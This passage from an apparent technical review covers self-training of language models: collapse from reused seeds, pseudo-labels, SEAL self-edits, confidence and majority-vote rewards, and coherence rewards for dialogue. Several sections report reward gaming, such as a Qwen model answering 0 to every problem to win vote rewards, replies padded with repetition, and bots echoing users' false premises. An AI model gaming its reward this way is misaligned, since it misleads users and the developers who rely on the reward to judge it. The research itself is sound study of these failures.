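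How fast collapse happens is also uncertain, and *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) casts doubt on some of the dramatic results. A computer derives its "random" numbers from a starting value, the seed. In vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, giving one seed to a whole batch of requests gives every request the same random draws. If the next generation reuses that seed, the same draws again favor the tokens that were chosen by chance in the previous round, which training has already made more likely, so the noise no longer averages out.

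Liu and Han had small open models continue 4,200 openings of Wikipedia paragraphs, kept 2,100 of the results after a quality filter, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. They measured variety as the share of four-word sequences that were unique. For StableLM-2-1.6B, this share fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three generations when the same random seed was reused throughout. It ended at 0.95 when the shared seed changed every generation, and at 0.999 when every request had its own seed. Separate seeds prevented the rapid loss in all seven models where it had occurred.

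Changing the seed after training did not fully undo the harm. With a repeated seed, one phrase had spread to every sample from StableLM-2-1.6B. When Liu and Han sampled from the same trained weights with separate seeds, 46% of the samples still began with that phrase.

Using separate seeds did not make training on self-written text safe either. Five of the eight models drifted slowly, with perplexity rising by between a third and about 100% over three generations. The other three became incoherent. By the third generation, 93% of samples from one of these, Granite-3.3-2B, contained long runs of symbols. Its variety score stayed near 1 because the gibberish rarely repeated, so a developer who monitored only for repetition would have missed the problem.

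It is unclear how many earlier results a repeated seed distorted. Liu and Han found the pattern in the only published project they checked, a peer-reviewed 2025 project by Kazdan and colleagues, where three quarters of the released texts from one round occurred 54 to 60 times each. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also generated their stories with vLLM, so their replacement results are worth checking. A repeated seed probably doesn't explain the result of Shumailov and colleagues, because they used beam search, which normally involves no random draws.

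*Model Collapse* (2026) notes that researchers have so far observed collapse mainly in experiments, and those experiments differ from updating a model during use. Most restart from the original weights each round, so only the text carries over. *SIGMA* (2026) distinguishes this from true recursion, in which each round also inherits the previous round's weights, as a continuously updated assistant would. Liu and Han tested inheritance on StableLM-2-1.6B with separate seeds and found no extra damage over five generations. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one small model and far fewer rounds than a month of daily updates would involve.

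### Pseudo-labels and confirmation bias

Pseudo-labels are a model's own answers, treated as correct for training. Developers usually use the model's most likely answer, which is equivalent to sampling at temperature zero, rather than a randomly sampled one. Every update then favours that same answer.

Suppose a model's preferred answers to 100 questions are used as pseudo-labels, and 70 of them are right. If the model learns all 100 labels perfectly, it still gets 70 right, but it now gives the 30 wrong answers with complete confidence. Researchers use the term confirmation bias for this effect, in which training on its own mistakes makes a model more certain of them.

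The usual safeguard is to keep only answers above a confidence threshold, say 90%. This helps if confident answers are more often right, but confident mistakes still get through. Training then raises the model's confidence in those mistakes, and possibly in similar ones that had been below the threshold, which would then pass the filter in the next round.

Pseudo-labels can still improve accuracy when the mistakes are scattered. If the 70 correct labels follow a common rule and the 30 wrong ones don't, a network may learn the rule and apply it to some of the questions it had got wrong. A consistent misconception lowers accuracy instead, because the wrong labels then also follow a rule that the network can learn. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, describes flawed self-evaluation that reinforces a model's incorrect beliefs, and reports that asking a model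 to refine its own text usually stops helping after a few rounds.

### Where useful information can come from

Self-written text becomes more useful if something outside the model filters it. Suppose a model solves a programming task correctly 20% of the time, and 90% of the correct programs and 10% of the wrong ones pass a test. Of 1,000 programs, 180 correct and 80 wrong ones pass. Refitting the model to the programs that passed raises its accuracy to 69%, and a second round of generating, testing and refitting raises it to 95%.

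Each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the ratio of the two pass rates, which is 9 in this example. If the test passed correct and wrong programs equally often, the ratio would be 1 and the model would stay at 20%. If it passed wrong programs more often, the model would get worse every round. Even with a good test, a growing share of the remaining mistakes are ones the test can't catch.

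A source document can supply information too. A developer can ask the model to restate a document and then train it on the restatement without showing it the document. The text comes from π(y | document), while the training changes π(y), so the two no longer cancel. The average is now

Σ π(y | document) × ∇ log π(y) = −∇ KL(π(· | document) ‖ π(·))

Each gradient step makes the model's behavior without the document a little more like its behavior with it. This is a form of self-distillation, and a user's message can replace the document. Saka's successful rule training worked this way. But the model can still misread the document, and the document can be wrong.

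### SEAL: learning what to write

An accurate restatement may still be poor training data. The outside test can check for this by training a model on the text and measuring the result. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) built a system called SEAL on this idea, described in *Self-Adapting Language Models*. They present it as an alternative to rewarding majority votes or confidence, which they consider limited by the model's own ability to judge answers.

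In SEAL, a model reads new material and writes a self-edit, which is text that determines how to update its weights. For a factual passage, the self-edit is a list of implications, meaning statements that follow from the passage or restate it. The system then runs two loops.

The inner loop fine-tunes the model on the passage and the self-edit, using a LoRA adapter. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it:

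updated weights θ′ = fine-tune(θ, self-edit)

reward r = how well θ′ answers the questions

The outer loop trains the model to write better self-edits, with the policy gradient from the first section:

update direction ≈ average of [ r × ∇ log π_θ(self-edit | passage) ]

When r is either 1 or 0, this reduces to training only on the successful self-edits. For the factual passages, Zweiger and colleagues ran two rounds, each with 50 passages and five sampled self-edits per passage. They tested every self-edit in three separate fine-tuning runs, then trained the model to write the best one for each passage. More elaborate reinforcement-learning methods proved unstable.

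They tested the result on 200 new passages with 974 questions, using Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly without the passage.

| Training material | One passage at a time | All 200 together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and its own implications, before the outer loop | 39.7 | 41.0 |
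| Passage and implications by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and its own implications, after the outer loop (SEAL) | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone did almost nothing. Adding implications the model wrote itself gained 6.2 points for single passages, and the outer loop added another 7.3. SEAL's lead over the much larger GPT-4.1 with single passages is only about seven questions, so it is safer to call that a tie. The lead is larger with all 200 passages together.

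The wording of the prompt affected the score about as much as the reward did. The untrained model scored 49.4% when simply asked to rewrite the passage in a few different ways, more than SEAL scored with its standard prompt. Two rounds of the outer loop raised that to 55.6%. Across the five prompts tested, the outer loop added between 2.5 and 11.4 points, but a developer could get much of the benefit from a better prompt, without reinforcement learning.

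SEAL can also choose training settings. In a test on visual puzzles, each self-edit specified the learning rate, the number of training passes and how to transform the examples. With a 1-billion-parameter model, 72.5% of the self-edits led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before the outer loop. The model solved none of the puzzles without weight updates, and a human-designed configuration solved all of them. The test had only eight puzzles, which the researchers had chosen because the model could solve them with the right settings.

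Most of these results come from updates that start from the same weights each time. To test updates that accumulate, Zweiger and colleagues updated the model on eight passages in sequence, retesting it on all the earlier passages after each update. Its accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined, though it did not collapse completely. The outer loop had rewarded each self-edit only for how much the model learned about that edit's passage, so damage to older knowledge did not lower the reward. They suggest adding a penalty for such damage, one of several possible remedies for forgetting, but did not test it.

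The reward also takes a lot of computation. Each self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds to evaluate, and one round of 750 fine-tuning runs took about six hours on two high-end processors. Most of this computation happens in the outer loop, which a developer could run before release. After that, the model would only have to write a self-edit and train on it.

A bigger obstacle to learning from live conversations is that every passage in the outer loop came with questions and reference answers, which users rarely supply. Zweiger and colleagues propose letting the model write the questions while it can still see the passage, which would make the method work on any text. But if the model misread the passage, the error could appear in both the training text and the test, and the reward would then favour the self-edits that best taught the error.

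## Rewarding confidence and agreement

Several research groups have tried replacing the reference answers that SEAL needs with rewards for being confident in a reply, or for giving the same answer every time the model attempts a problem. In many experiments these intrinsic rewards raise test scores at first, but if training continues, the model usually becomes more certain and less accurate.

### Five rewards without an answer key

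Suppose the model writes a reply of T tokens. Let p_t be the probability it gave to the token it wrote at position t, and π_t its distribution over the whole vocabulary at that position. The entropy of that distribution is H_t = −Σ π_t(v) × log π_t(v), summed over all tokens v. It is low when the model strongly prefers a few tokens. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared five rewards. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check.)

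| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Token-level entropy | −(1/T) × Σ H_t |
| Sequence log-probability | (1/T) × Σ log p_t |
| Raw probability | p_1 × p_2 × ... × p_T |
| Self-certainty | (1/T) × Σ KL(U ‖ π_t) |
| Majority vote | 1 if the reply's final answer is the most common one among N samples, otherwise 0 |

The self-certainty reward measures how far the model's token probabilities are from U, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability.

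The library model assigns 0.80 to "six" and 0.20 to "eight", which gives an entropy of 0.50 and a self-certainty of 0.22. An even split would give 0.69 and 0. Swapping the model's two probabilities would change neither its entropy nor its self-certainty.

The best-known voting method is TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025. It samples several answers to each problem, takes the most common one as the pseudo-label, and gives a reward of 1 to every sample that matches it. The updated model then produces the samples for the next vote, so the labels change along with the model. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes the same loop.

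Most of these experiments turn rewards into updates with GRPO, which compares each reply's reward with the average for replies to the same prompt. If five of eight replies agree, and those five earn a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.625. The five majority replies score 0.375 above it, so the update makes them more likely and the other three less likely. If all eight agree, every reward equals the average and the prompt adds nothing to the update.

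### Early gains, and gains from meaningless rewards

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites an early result in which TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, from 66.4% to 85.2%. Both figures come from a vote over 64 samples.

He and colleagues made a more demanding comparison on a small set of competition problems. Before training, the majority vote over 1,024 answers from the same model was right 50.8% of the time. After TTRL on the same problems, without the correct answers, a single reply was right 68.1% of the time. For a 1.5-billion-parameter version, the figures were 37.3% and 48.9%. If training had only taught each model to give its usual answer every time, a single reply could not have beaten the earlier vote, so training on some problems must have helped with others.

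Wilson and colleagues conclude from earlier work that training without labels, including training on self-certainty, often achieves most of the gain of training on correct answers. *No Free Lunch* (2025), cited by He and colleagues, attributes the early gains from entropy rewards to the model learning to format its answers correctly, and the later losses to the model suppressing uncertain linking words that its reasoning depends on.

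Some of the gains from intrinsic rewards may not depend on the rewards being accurate. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Shao and colleagues that random or even incorrect rewards sometimes improve a model as much as correct ones. Wilson and colleagues note that this happens with Qwen models, Alibaba's family of open models, which provide much of the evidence for intrinsic rewards.

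In a related test, Rahman and colleagues took 2,048 training problems and replaced a chosen share of the correct answers with the model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on maths and science with 70% of the labels wrong. Meta's Llama models did worse once half the labels were wrong, and so did Qwen on puzzles about graphs, which probably resembled little in its pretraining data.

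A random reward contains no information about which answers are right, and its average policy gradient is zero for the same reason a constant reward's is. Any gain must therefore come from something else. The model may learn the expected answer format, or the details of the update rule may favour habits from pretraining that happen to suit maths. Training on votes could raise scores in the same ways. A higher maths score after TTRL is therefore weak evidence that the votes picked out correct answers, unless the researchers also trained a copy on random rewards and tried a model from another family.

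### How voting strengthens the majority answer

He and colleagues worked out what repeated voting does to a single problem. Let p be the total probability of all replies that end in the majority answer. These replies get a reward of 1 and all others get 0. The KL-penalised optimum then multiplies the probability of every majority reply by e^(1/β), before rescaling:

p′ = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

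Written as odds, this becomes

p′ / (1 − p′) = e^(1/β) × p / (1 − p)

so each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by the same factor. These factors compound, because the derivation uses the latest model as the reference in every round.

With β at about 1.44, each round doubles the odds. Suppose a wrong answer starts with a probability of 0.40 and the right one with 0.35.

| Round | Wrong majority answer | Right answer | All other answers |
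|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

The average reward rises from 0.40 to 0.84 while accuracy falls from 35% to 9%, so a developer who watched only the reward would think training was going well. If the right answer had started at 0.40 instead, the same three rounds would have raised accuracy to 84%.

A theorem by He and colleagues shows that, as this process continues, the probability of the initial majority answer approaches 1 geometrically, meaning that the remaining gap shrinks by a roughly constant factor each round. This is another case of sharpening, as with low-temperature sampling. The lines of reasoning that lead to the majority answer keep their original proportions relative to each other, so voting does not favour a sound argument over a lucky guess.

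### What the theorem assumes

The theorem has two stated assumptions. The majority answer never changes, and its probability rises in every round.

The majority answer is stable if each vote has enough samples. Most of He and colleagues' training runs used eight, which is few when two answers are close. In the example above, if the other answers are all rare, the right answer gets more votes than the wrong one in about 36% of eight-sample votes and ties with it in another 16%. Winning the first vote would raise the right answer's probability from 0.35 to 0.52, and later votes would then probably favour it. Luck in the first few votes can therefore decide which of two close answers the model ends up with.

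The result doesn't follow from a rising probability alone. The probability could go from 0.40 to 0.50, 0.55 and 0.575, with the gain halving each time, and never pass 0.60. The proof in the appendix uses the stronger condition that every update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance from p to p′. This fraction can be small, so convergence can be geometric even if individual updates don't end near the optimum.

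But the theorem's rate, with the gap shrinking by a factor of e^(−1/β) per round, holds only if every update goes all the way to the optimum. In the doubling example, full steps eventually halve the gap each round, while steps that cover a tenth of the distance shrink it by about 5%.

He and colleagues checked the assumptions on four maths problems, with 1,024 samples per vote. The majority answer to each problem stayed the same, and its probability rose from between 7% and 15% to at least 98.5% in 50 steps. The theorem therefore seems to predict the correct direction of change, but its rate is of little practical use because their main experiments had no KL penalty, and so no β to put into the formula.

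The full proof also covers only majority voting. The proof for entropy, log-probability and raw probability is a sketch, and He and colleagues say that self-certainty needs a separate analysis. Their broader claim that all intrinsic rewards sharpen the model's initial preferences depends partly on experiments.

### Rise, then fall

In the main experiment, He and colleagues trained two copies of a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on DAPO-17k, a collection of about 17,000 maths problems. One copy learned from votes and the other from the correct answers. On three sets of competition problems, the copy trained on votes matched or beat the other at first, but its accuracy later fell while its reward kept rising.

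They tried to prevent this by varying four settings for each of the five rewards. For voting, the results were as follows:

- Taking more samples made each vote more reliable but brought the collapse forward. It came within 180 steps with 32 samples and within 220 with 16, while runs with eight or fewer stayed stable for a full pass through the data.
- Splitting each batch of replies into many small updates was much worse. With one problem per update, the model collapsed within 20 steps, because most of the updates used rewards computed for an older version of it.
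- A low sampling temperature made the labels unstable, and a high one delayed the decline but lowered the peak.
- A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.005 delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps.

They then combined the most stable settings and trained for longer. The model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

He and colleagues conclude that the collapse is a fundamental limit that better engineering won't remove. Their tests make this convincing for small models trained on thousands of maths problems. The KL result is less conclusive, since they report only one coefficient. A stronger penalty might have kept the model closer to its starting point, though it would probably also have prevented the early gains.

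A second experiment tested whether the training corrects mistakes or only strengthens existing preferences. The researchers trained the same model on one maths problem at a time, for 100 rounds each, using sequence log-probability as the reward. In only three of the 25 runs did the model's preferred answer change from wrong to right (two runs) or from right to wrong (one run). In the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it already preferred, whether or not it was correct.

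In both corrected problems, the model's preferred answer was wrong at the start, but the sample with the highest reward was usually right. Confidence in a whole line of reasoning can contain information that the model's default answer doesn't reflect, but this was rare in these runs.

### Short answers, repetition and zeros

All five rewards favour certainty, but a model can become more certain in several ways, and the formulas affect which one it finds.

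In He and colleagues' tests, voting and self-certainty led to a gradual decline. Voting depends only on the final answer, so it puts no direct pressure on the wording. Self-certainty compares the model's predictions with a uniform distribution, which they consider gentler than maximising the probability of the model's own words.

Rewarding raw probability led to shorter and shorter answers, because every extra token multiplies the reward by a number below one. A three-token reply with a probability of 0.80 per token scores 0.51, while a ten-token reply with 0.90 per token scores only 0.35, although the model was more confident at every step. The reward therefore discourages worked solutions, which are long.

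Averaging over tokens removes that penalty but can favor longer replies. The ten-token reply has an average log-probability of −0.105. If the model adds 90 repeated tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, the average improves to −0.020. Both averaged rewards, token-level entropy and sequence log-probability, led the model to pad its replies with repetition. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that a model trained with an entropy reward also repeated a handful of tokens until it reached the length limit.

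Rahman and colleagues got a much worse result for self-certainty. Training on it led to collapse in every combination of model and subject they tried, and even a Qwen model with extra maths training lasted only about 200 steps. The two groups used different models and data, which may explain the different results, but a developer shouldn't count on self-certainty being the safe choice.

The plainest case of reward gaming in these experiments involved Qwen2.5-3B, which improved for a time when trained on science problems with majority votes and then collapsed. Late in training, the model correctly calculated 68.4 grams of sucrose for one problem and derived the expression needed for another, but gave 0 as its final answer to both. All the other samples also gave 0, so 0 was the majority answer and every reply earned the full reward.

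Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) had described this shortcut a year earlier in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, and *Co-rewarding* shows another model doing the same thing after reasoning correctly. The sharpening theorem instead predicts that the model will settle on its initial majority answer to each problem, and 0 probably wasn't the usual answer to a question about sucrose. But the theorem treats each problem separately, while a real model uses the same weights for all of them, so a single habit of answering 0 can produce perfect agreement on every problem.

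How long a model lasts depends heavily on its earlier training. In Rahman and colleagues' main comparison, majority voting worked only for the Qwen models with extra maths training. A Llama model also improved under majority voting after they continued its pretraining on 52 billion tokens of maths and fine-tuned it on worked solutions with explicit reasoning. The same pretraining followed by fine-tuning on final solutions alone did not have this effect. They think the difference is whether the model's reasoning supports its answers, because a model that gets answers right without sound reasoning has little that carries over to new problems.

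### Training on a few problems

Whether the collapse happens can depend on the number of training problems. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on random subsets of DAPO-17k, with 600 updates per run. With 32 or 128 problems, the model reached near-total agreement and stayed accurate. With 512 or more, it gamed the reward. They repeated the runs with 32 and 512 problems from three random seeds and saw the same difference each time.

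They think a small set makes the model memorise its answers to those problems, while a large one changes how it answers in general. This fits the KL divergence from the original model, which after 600 updates was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. Accuracy also improved and remained stable when they trained on the 40 problems of one competition and tested on those problems and on another competition.

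He and colleagues then tried an extreme case, training the model on 32 problems for which its majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the pseudo-labels was correct, yet accuracy on the two competitions still rose. They take this as a sign that training on small sets is safe. But the result also looks a lot like the gains from random rewards, because correct labels can't explain the improvement and it occurred in the model family known for improving under meaningless rewards.

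A similar experiment trained the model on one problem at a time. Training on any of six problems where the model's most confident sample was usually wrong led it to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong. However, these were the same two it had learned to solve when trained on them directly, so they were favourable cases for sharpening.

These results support using intrinsic rewards for test-time training on a small batch of problems. They are weaker evidence for using them in a model that keeps its updates and goes on to new prompts the next day, because its training set grows large over time.

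### When wrong votes cancel out

In October 2026, Wilson and colleagues argued that looking at one problem at a time is misleading, because a training step adds up the gradients from a whole batch. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong label therefore does little harm by itself. The harm depends on whether the wrong labels in a batch all push the weights in a similar direction.

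They compare the update from votes with the one that correct labels would have produced:

vote update = (1 − s) × correct update + misdirection

Here s is shrinkage, which acts like a smaller learning rate, and misdirection is the part of the update at right angles to the correct one. If 100 wrong labels each push the weights by one unit, the total push is only about 10 units when their directions are unrelated, because most of it cancels, but 100 units when they all push the same way. Correct labels share a direction, so their total effect grows faster with batch size than that of scattered errors.

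Wilson and colleagues tested this on five Qwen and Llama models by computing both updates from the same replies. The update from votes on one half of the problems matched the correct update on the other half about as well as two correct updates matched each other. After they corrected for sampling noise, the cosine between the vote-based and correct updates was 1 within the margin of error, so on average the two pointed in the same direction. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems. They estimated that the combined update still made the right answer more likely on 82% of those.

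Their best evidence comes from deliberately corrupted rewards. When they flipped 20% of the correct rewards at random, the average direction of the update did not change. When they flipped the same share by a rule, penalising the longest correct replies and rewarding the shortest wrong ones, the cosine between the update and the correct one fell to 0.29. When they flipped 31% this way, it was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the correct one. Rewards for confidence, which favour the same kind of reply on every problem, also produced updates that differed in direction from the correct one. With self-certainty as the reward, the cosine was 0.90 on one small Qwen model, and only 0.76 to 0.79 on the two Llama models even after a correction for length.

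They also trained a model using majority votes as rewards. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of 134 difficult test problems. After 20 steps, it was right on 13 of those 66. None of the test problems were used in the training run, so the improvement must have come from weight changes made while training on other problems. Over all of MATH-500, the accuracy of a 64-sample vote rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with vote rewards and to 84.5% with rewards based on correct labels. Single-reply accuracy rose by 24 percentage points with vote rewards and 26 with correct labels. Training on votes thus mostly brought single replies closer to what a vote could already achieve, as expected from sharpening.

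This is compatible with the later collapse. The training ran for 20 steps on one model, while He and colleagues' copy of a similar model lasted hundreds of steps. Wilson and colleagues found that errors from successive steps already added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Answering 0 to everything is also the kind of shared error that doesn't cancel. Their argument explains why voting can work at first, even when many labels are wrong, but it doesn't show that errors will stay scattered as the model changes. They expect voting to fail for widespread misconceptions, or when the same prompts return until their errors accumulate.

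### Combined rewards

Several methods try to make agreement harder to fake. *Co-rewarding* has the model answer both the original question and a rephrased version, and bases the reward on agreement between the two. A mistake that depends on the wording is less likely to be the most common answer to both versions. In the paper's experiments, three simpler self-rewarding methods collapsed on two maths datasets, while Co-rewarding remained more stable. It also usually beat ordinary majority voting on the original questions, the rephrased ones or both together, so the extra questions alone don't explain the gain. But rephrasing doesn't obviously protect against a model that answers 0 to everything, since its answers to both versions would still agree.

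Zhang and colleagues' method, CoVo, examines the reasoning as well as the answer. It splits each solution into steps and measures, after every step, how probable the model finds each of the final answers that appeared among its samples. Two numbers summarise the result:

consistency = share of steps at which the solution's own final answer is the most probable

volatility = position of the last step at which another answer is more probable, as a fraction of the solution

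In their data, correct solutions tended to converge on their final answer early, which gave them high consistency and low volatility. A solution whose reasoning leads to 68.4 grams but whose final answer is 0 should score badly, as long as some other sample answers 68.4. The method adds a curiosity bonus for less predictable steps to keep the samples varied.

The formula combines these numbers by representing each solution as an arrow whose length is its consistency and whose angle is its volatility, then taking the length of the average arrow among solutions with the same answer. If all those solutions have the same volatility, their arrows point the same way and volatility doesn't affect the result, however high it is. The reward therefore penalises differences in volatility within a group more than volatility itself. If every sample gives the same answer, every step counts as consistent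 because there is no other answer to compare it with. So although CoVo can make it harder for a model to reach false agreement, it can detect little once the model has done so.

In the reported MATH-500 results, CoVo raised Llama3.2-3B-Instruct from 47.0% to 51.2%, close to the 51.8% it reached when trained on correct answers. With CoVo, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached 68.2%, compared with 65.4% when it was only given worked examples in the prompt. These final scores don't show how long the training would have stayed stable.

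He and colleagues think problems that are hard to solve but easy to check are more promising. They tested this on a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Rewarding the model based on its own checks of its expressions worked much better than rewarding log-probability. The reward became less accurate around step 200, as training pushed the model toward exploiting the checker, and then recovered. A base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, while an instruction-tuned version succeeded with both.

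### Prompts with no single answer

All of these experiments used problems with a definite answer, but most requests to an assistant don't have one. Voting requires software that can tell whether two replies give the same answer, which is easy for "68.4 grams" and hard for advice on a difficult conversation. A method called EMPO works around this by grouping replies by meaning and rewarding each reply according to the size of its group. But agreement doesn't make a wedding toast more correct, and rewarding the largest group would teach the model to write the same toast for everybody.

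Confidence rewards can score any text, so they are easier to apply to open-ended requests. But some of them led to very short or repetitive replies, and open-ended requests have no final answer that could be checked to reveal this damage.

A stream of user prompts also lacks the conditions that helped in the experiments. Users send new prompts every day, so the stream resembles the large training sets that led to collapse. The cancellation that Wilson and colleagues describe needs batches of diverse problems, and in their main model the shared signal began to dominate at around 40 to 50 prompts. An adapter trained on one person's conversations might see the same few subjects for weeks. Across many users, popular misconceptions would repeatedly produce the same wrong answer.

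The developer would also have trouble noticing the collapse. He et al. suggest using the step at which a model collapses as an easy measure of how well it suits reinforcement learning. They say this requires no correct answers, but they define collapse by comparing the vote's rewards with rewards based on correct answers. A developer who trains on live prompts would therefore need a separate set of questions with known answers, and would need to test the model on it often enough to stop training while accuracy was still rising. These tests would only cover the kinds of request that have a known answer.

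## Rewarding coherence in conversation

A coherence reward scores how well pieces of text fit together, so it applies to requests that have no single right answer. Researchers use "coherence" to mean that a reply fits the turns before it, that a speaker doesn't contradict itself, or that answers to different questions are consistent with each other. False statements can pass all three tests, and a model can often score well by saying very little or by repeating what the user just said.

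### Scoring a reply

The simplest test of fit compares the reply with the user's message. Software can count the words they share, or convert both into lists of numbers called embeddings and measure how closely these point in the same direction.

A more elaborate option is to train a small classifier to distinguish real conversations from ones altered by shuffling the turns or inserting a reply from elsewhere. The reward is the classifier's estimated probability that a conversation is real. This requires no human labelling, but an inserted reply is usually about a different subject, so the classifier can succeed just by recognising topics. "It closes at six" and "It closes at eight" would both look like real replies to a question about the library, even if only one were correct.

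A second language model can also score how well a reply fits the conversation so far, using the probability it assigns to that reply. If developers freeze this second model, its scores can't shift as the first model trains, unlike the confidence rewards. But it still gives ordinary replies the highest probability, whether or not they are true.

To catch contradictions, developers can use an entailment model, which reads two sentences and estimates whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. One possible reward is

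reward = 1 − highest P(contradiction | earlier statement, new reply)

where "highest" covers everything the speaker has said so far. An assistant that told the user "eight" and now says "six" loses nearly the whole reward, even if six is right. "Opening hours can vary" contradicts nothing and loses nothing. On its own, this reward discourages corrections and favours vagueness.

### A dialogue reward from 2016

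In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) tried to stop early chatbots from answering almost anything with "I don't know", and from getting stuck repeating "See you later" forever when two of them talked to each other. The models were small networks trained on subtitles, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but it is easy to see what each part of the reward does.

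Let m be the other speaker's message, b the bot's own previous turn, and a its new reply. N is the number of tokens in a text. The reward has three parts:

r₁ = −average over eight dull replies s of (1/N_s) × log P(s | a)

r₂ = −log cos(h_b, h_a)

r₃ = (1/N_a) × log P(a | b, m) + (1/N_m) × log P_back(m | a)

total = 0.25 r₁ + 0.25 r₂ + 0.5 r₃

The first part, ease of answering, is high when the new reply is unlikely to provoke something like "I have no idea". The second rewards new information, and rises as h_b and h_a, the network's internal summaries of the bot's last two turns, become less alike. The third measures fit in both directions. P comes from a separate, fixed model, and P_back comes from another fixed model that predicts the earlier message from the reply.

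Li and colleagues describe r₃ as mutual information, meaning how much one text helps predict the other. It captures this mainly through the backward term, which scores how well the reply predicts what came before it. "I don't know" could follow almost any question, so it gives little help in guessing which one was asked.

They had two copies of the bot talk to each other for up to five turns and trained it with the policy gradient. Simulated conversations then lasted an average of 4.48 turns before turning dull or repetitive, compared with 2.68 for an ordinary model and 3.40 for one trained on mutual information alone. Both this measure and the reward used a list of eight dull phrases, so the human judgments are better evidence. Judges preferred the new bot's whole conversations in 72% of cases and the mutual-information model's in 12%, but for single replies the split was only 40% to 36%.

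The bot also exploited gaps in the reward. It tended to end replies with a question, which makes a turn easy to answer. Two copies sometimes repeatedly asked for each other's name and age. r₂ compares only a bot's consecutive turns, so a bot that alternates between two lines avoids the penalty.

Developers have mostly replaced hand-written lists of dull phrases with learned reward models and model judges. They still sample whole replies, update with the policy gradient, and use a frozen model to score or restrain the one in training. The newer methods for checking sets of answers still rely on predicting one text from another.

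### Why repeating the user scores well

Suppose a user writes, "The library closes at eight, so I'll go at seven," but it actually closes at six. The table gives r₃ for three possible replies, using invented average probabilities per token.

| Reply | Forward probability | Backward probability | r₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, the library closes at eight." | 0.50 | 0.60 | −1.20 |
| "It closes at six." | 0.20 | 0.20 | −3.22 |
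| "OK, sounds good." | 0.60 | 0.05 | −3.51 |

The dull reply scores highest on the forward term alone because it could follow almost any message. The backward term removes that advantage but gives an even larger one to the echo, since a reply that repeats the user's words makes the message easy to guess. The correct reply scores poorly on both terms because it is hard to predict from the message, and the message is hard to predict from it. Li and colleagues' repetition penalty wouldn't penalize the echo either, because it compares the reply with the bot's own previous turn, not the user's.

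The echo also leaves the false premise unchallenged. This differs from sycophancy learned from user approval, because no user has approved anything, but the behaviour could look the same.

Training on this score can overturn a model's initial preference for the right answer. Suppose the reference model gives the correct reply a probability of 60% and each of the other two 20%. With r₃ as the reward and a KL penalty of β = 1, the best policy gives the echo 67% and the correct reply 27%. Raising β to 4 leaves the correct reply at 54% and the echo at 30%. A stronger penalty reduces the shift, but no value of β makes the correct reply more likely than it was before training.

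### Similarity rewards on human conversations

Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, tested similarity rewards on conversations with real people. They put dozens of chatbots online, collected about 45,000 pairs of user messages and replies, and trained new bots on this fixed collection. Before training, they looked for automatic scores that were higher in upvoted replies, and chose several, including similarity to the user's message.

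Eighty paid participants then rated the new bots on five seven-point scales, for a maximum total of 35. The original bot, trained only to imitate conversations, scored 16.03. A bot rewarded for sharing words with the user scored 14.60, and one rewarded for similar sentence embeddings scored 12.85.

Participants didn't even find the embedding bot more relevant. They rated it 2.03 out of 7 for relatedness, against 2.43 for the original, a difference within the margin of error. It scored much more clearly below the original on diversity, at 2.38 against 4.05. Similarity had been a sign of a good reply in the collected conversations, but rewarding it didn't produce better replies.

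All of these single-reward bots had a KL penalty towards a pretrained language model. In a separate comparison, Jaques and colleagues found that adding the penalty raised a bot's total score from 8.70 to 12.18. Without it, a bot rewarded for asking questions produced only long strings of half-grammatical questions. The penalty kept the language plausible, but every bot trained with reinforcement learning still scored below the original. Jaques and colleagues suspect that the small dataset led the bots to repeat a narrow range of successful exchanges.

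Changing the reward also affected the results. Among the bots trained with a single reward, the one rewarded for avoiding repetition did best, at 15.48. *Learning as Conversation* (2022) describes a related experiment with a bot that teaches people about a subject. Rewarding only coherence made its conversations more coherent but less informative, while rewarding only coverage of the material made them less coherent. Combining the two rewards gave a better balance than either alone.

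### Internal coherence maximization

A wrong answer can fit a single message more easily than it can fit hundreds of other answers. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) uses this idea to label training data without human judgments. Its method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels in which each label is likely, according to a pretrained model, given the others.

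Each example is a claim, such as "this solution to the maths problem is correct", and its label is True or False. ICM scores a complete set of labels by

U = α × Σ log P(label i | claim i, all the other labelled claims) − number of contradictions

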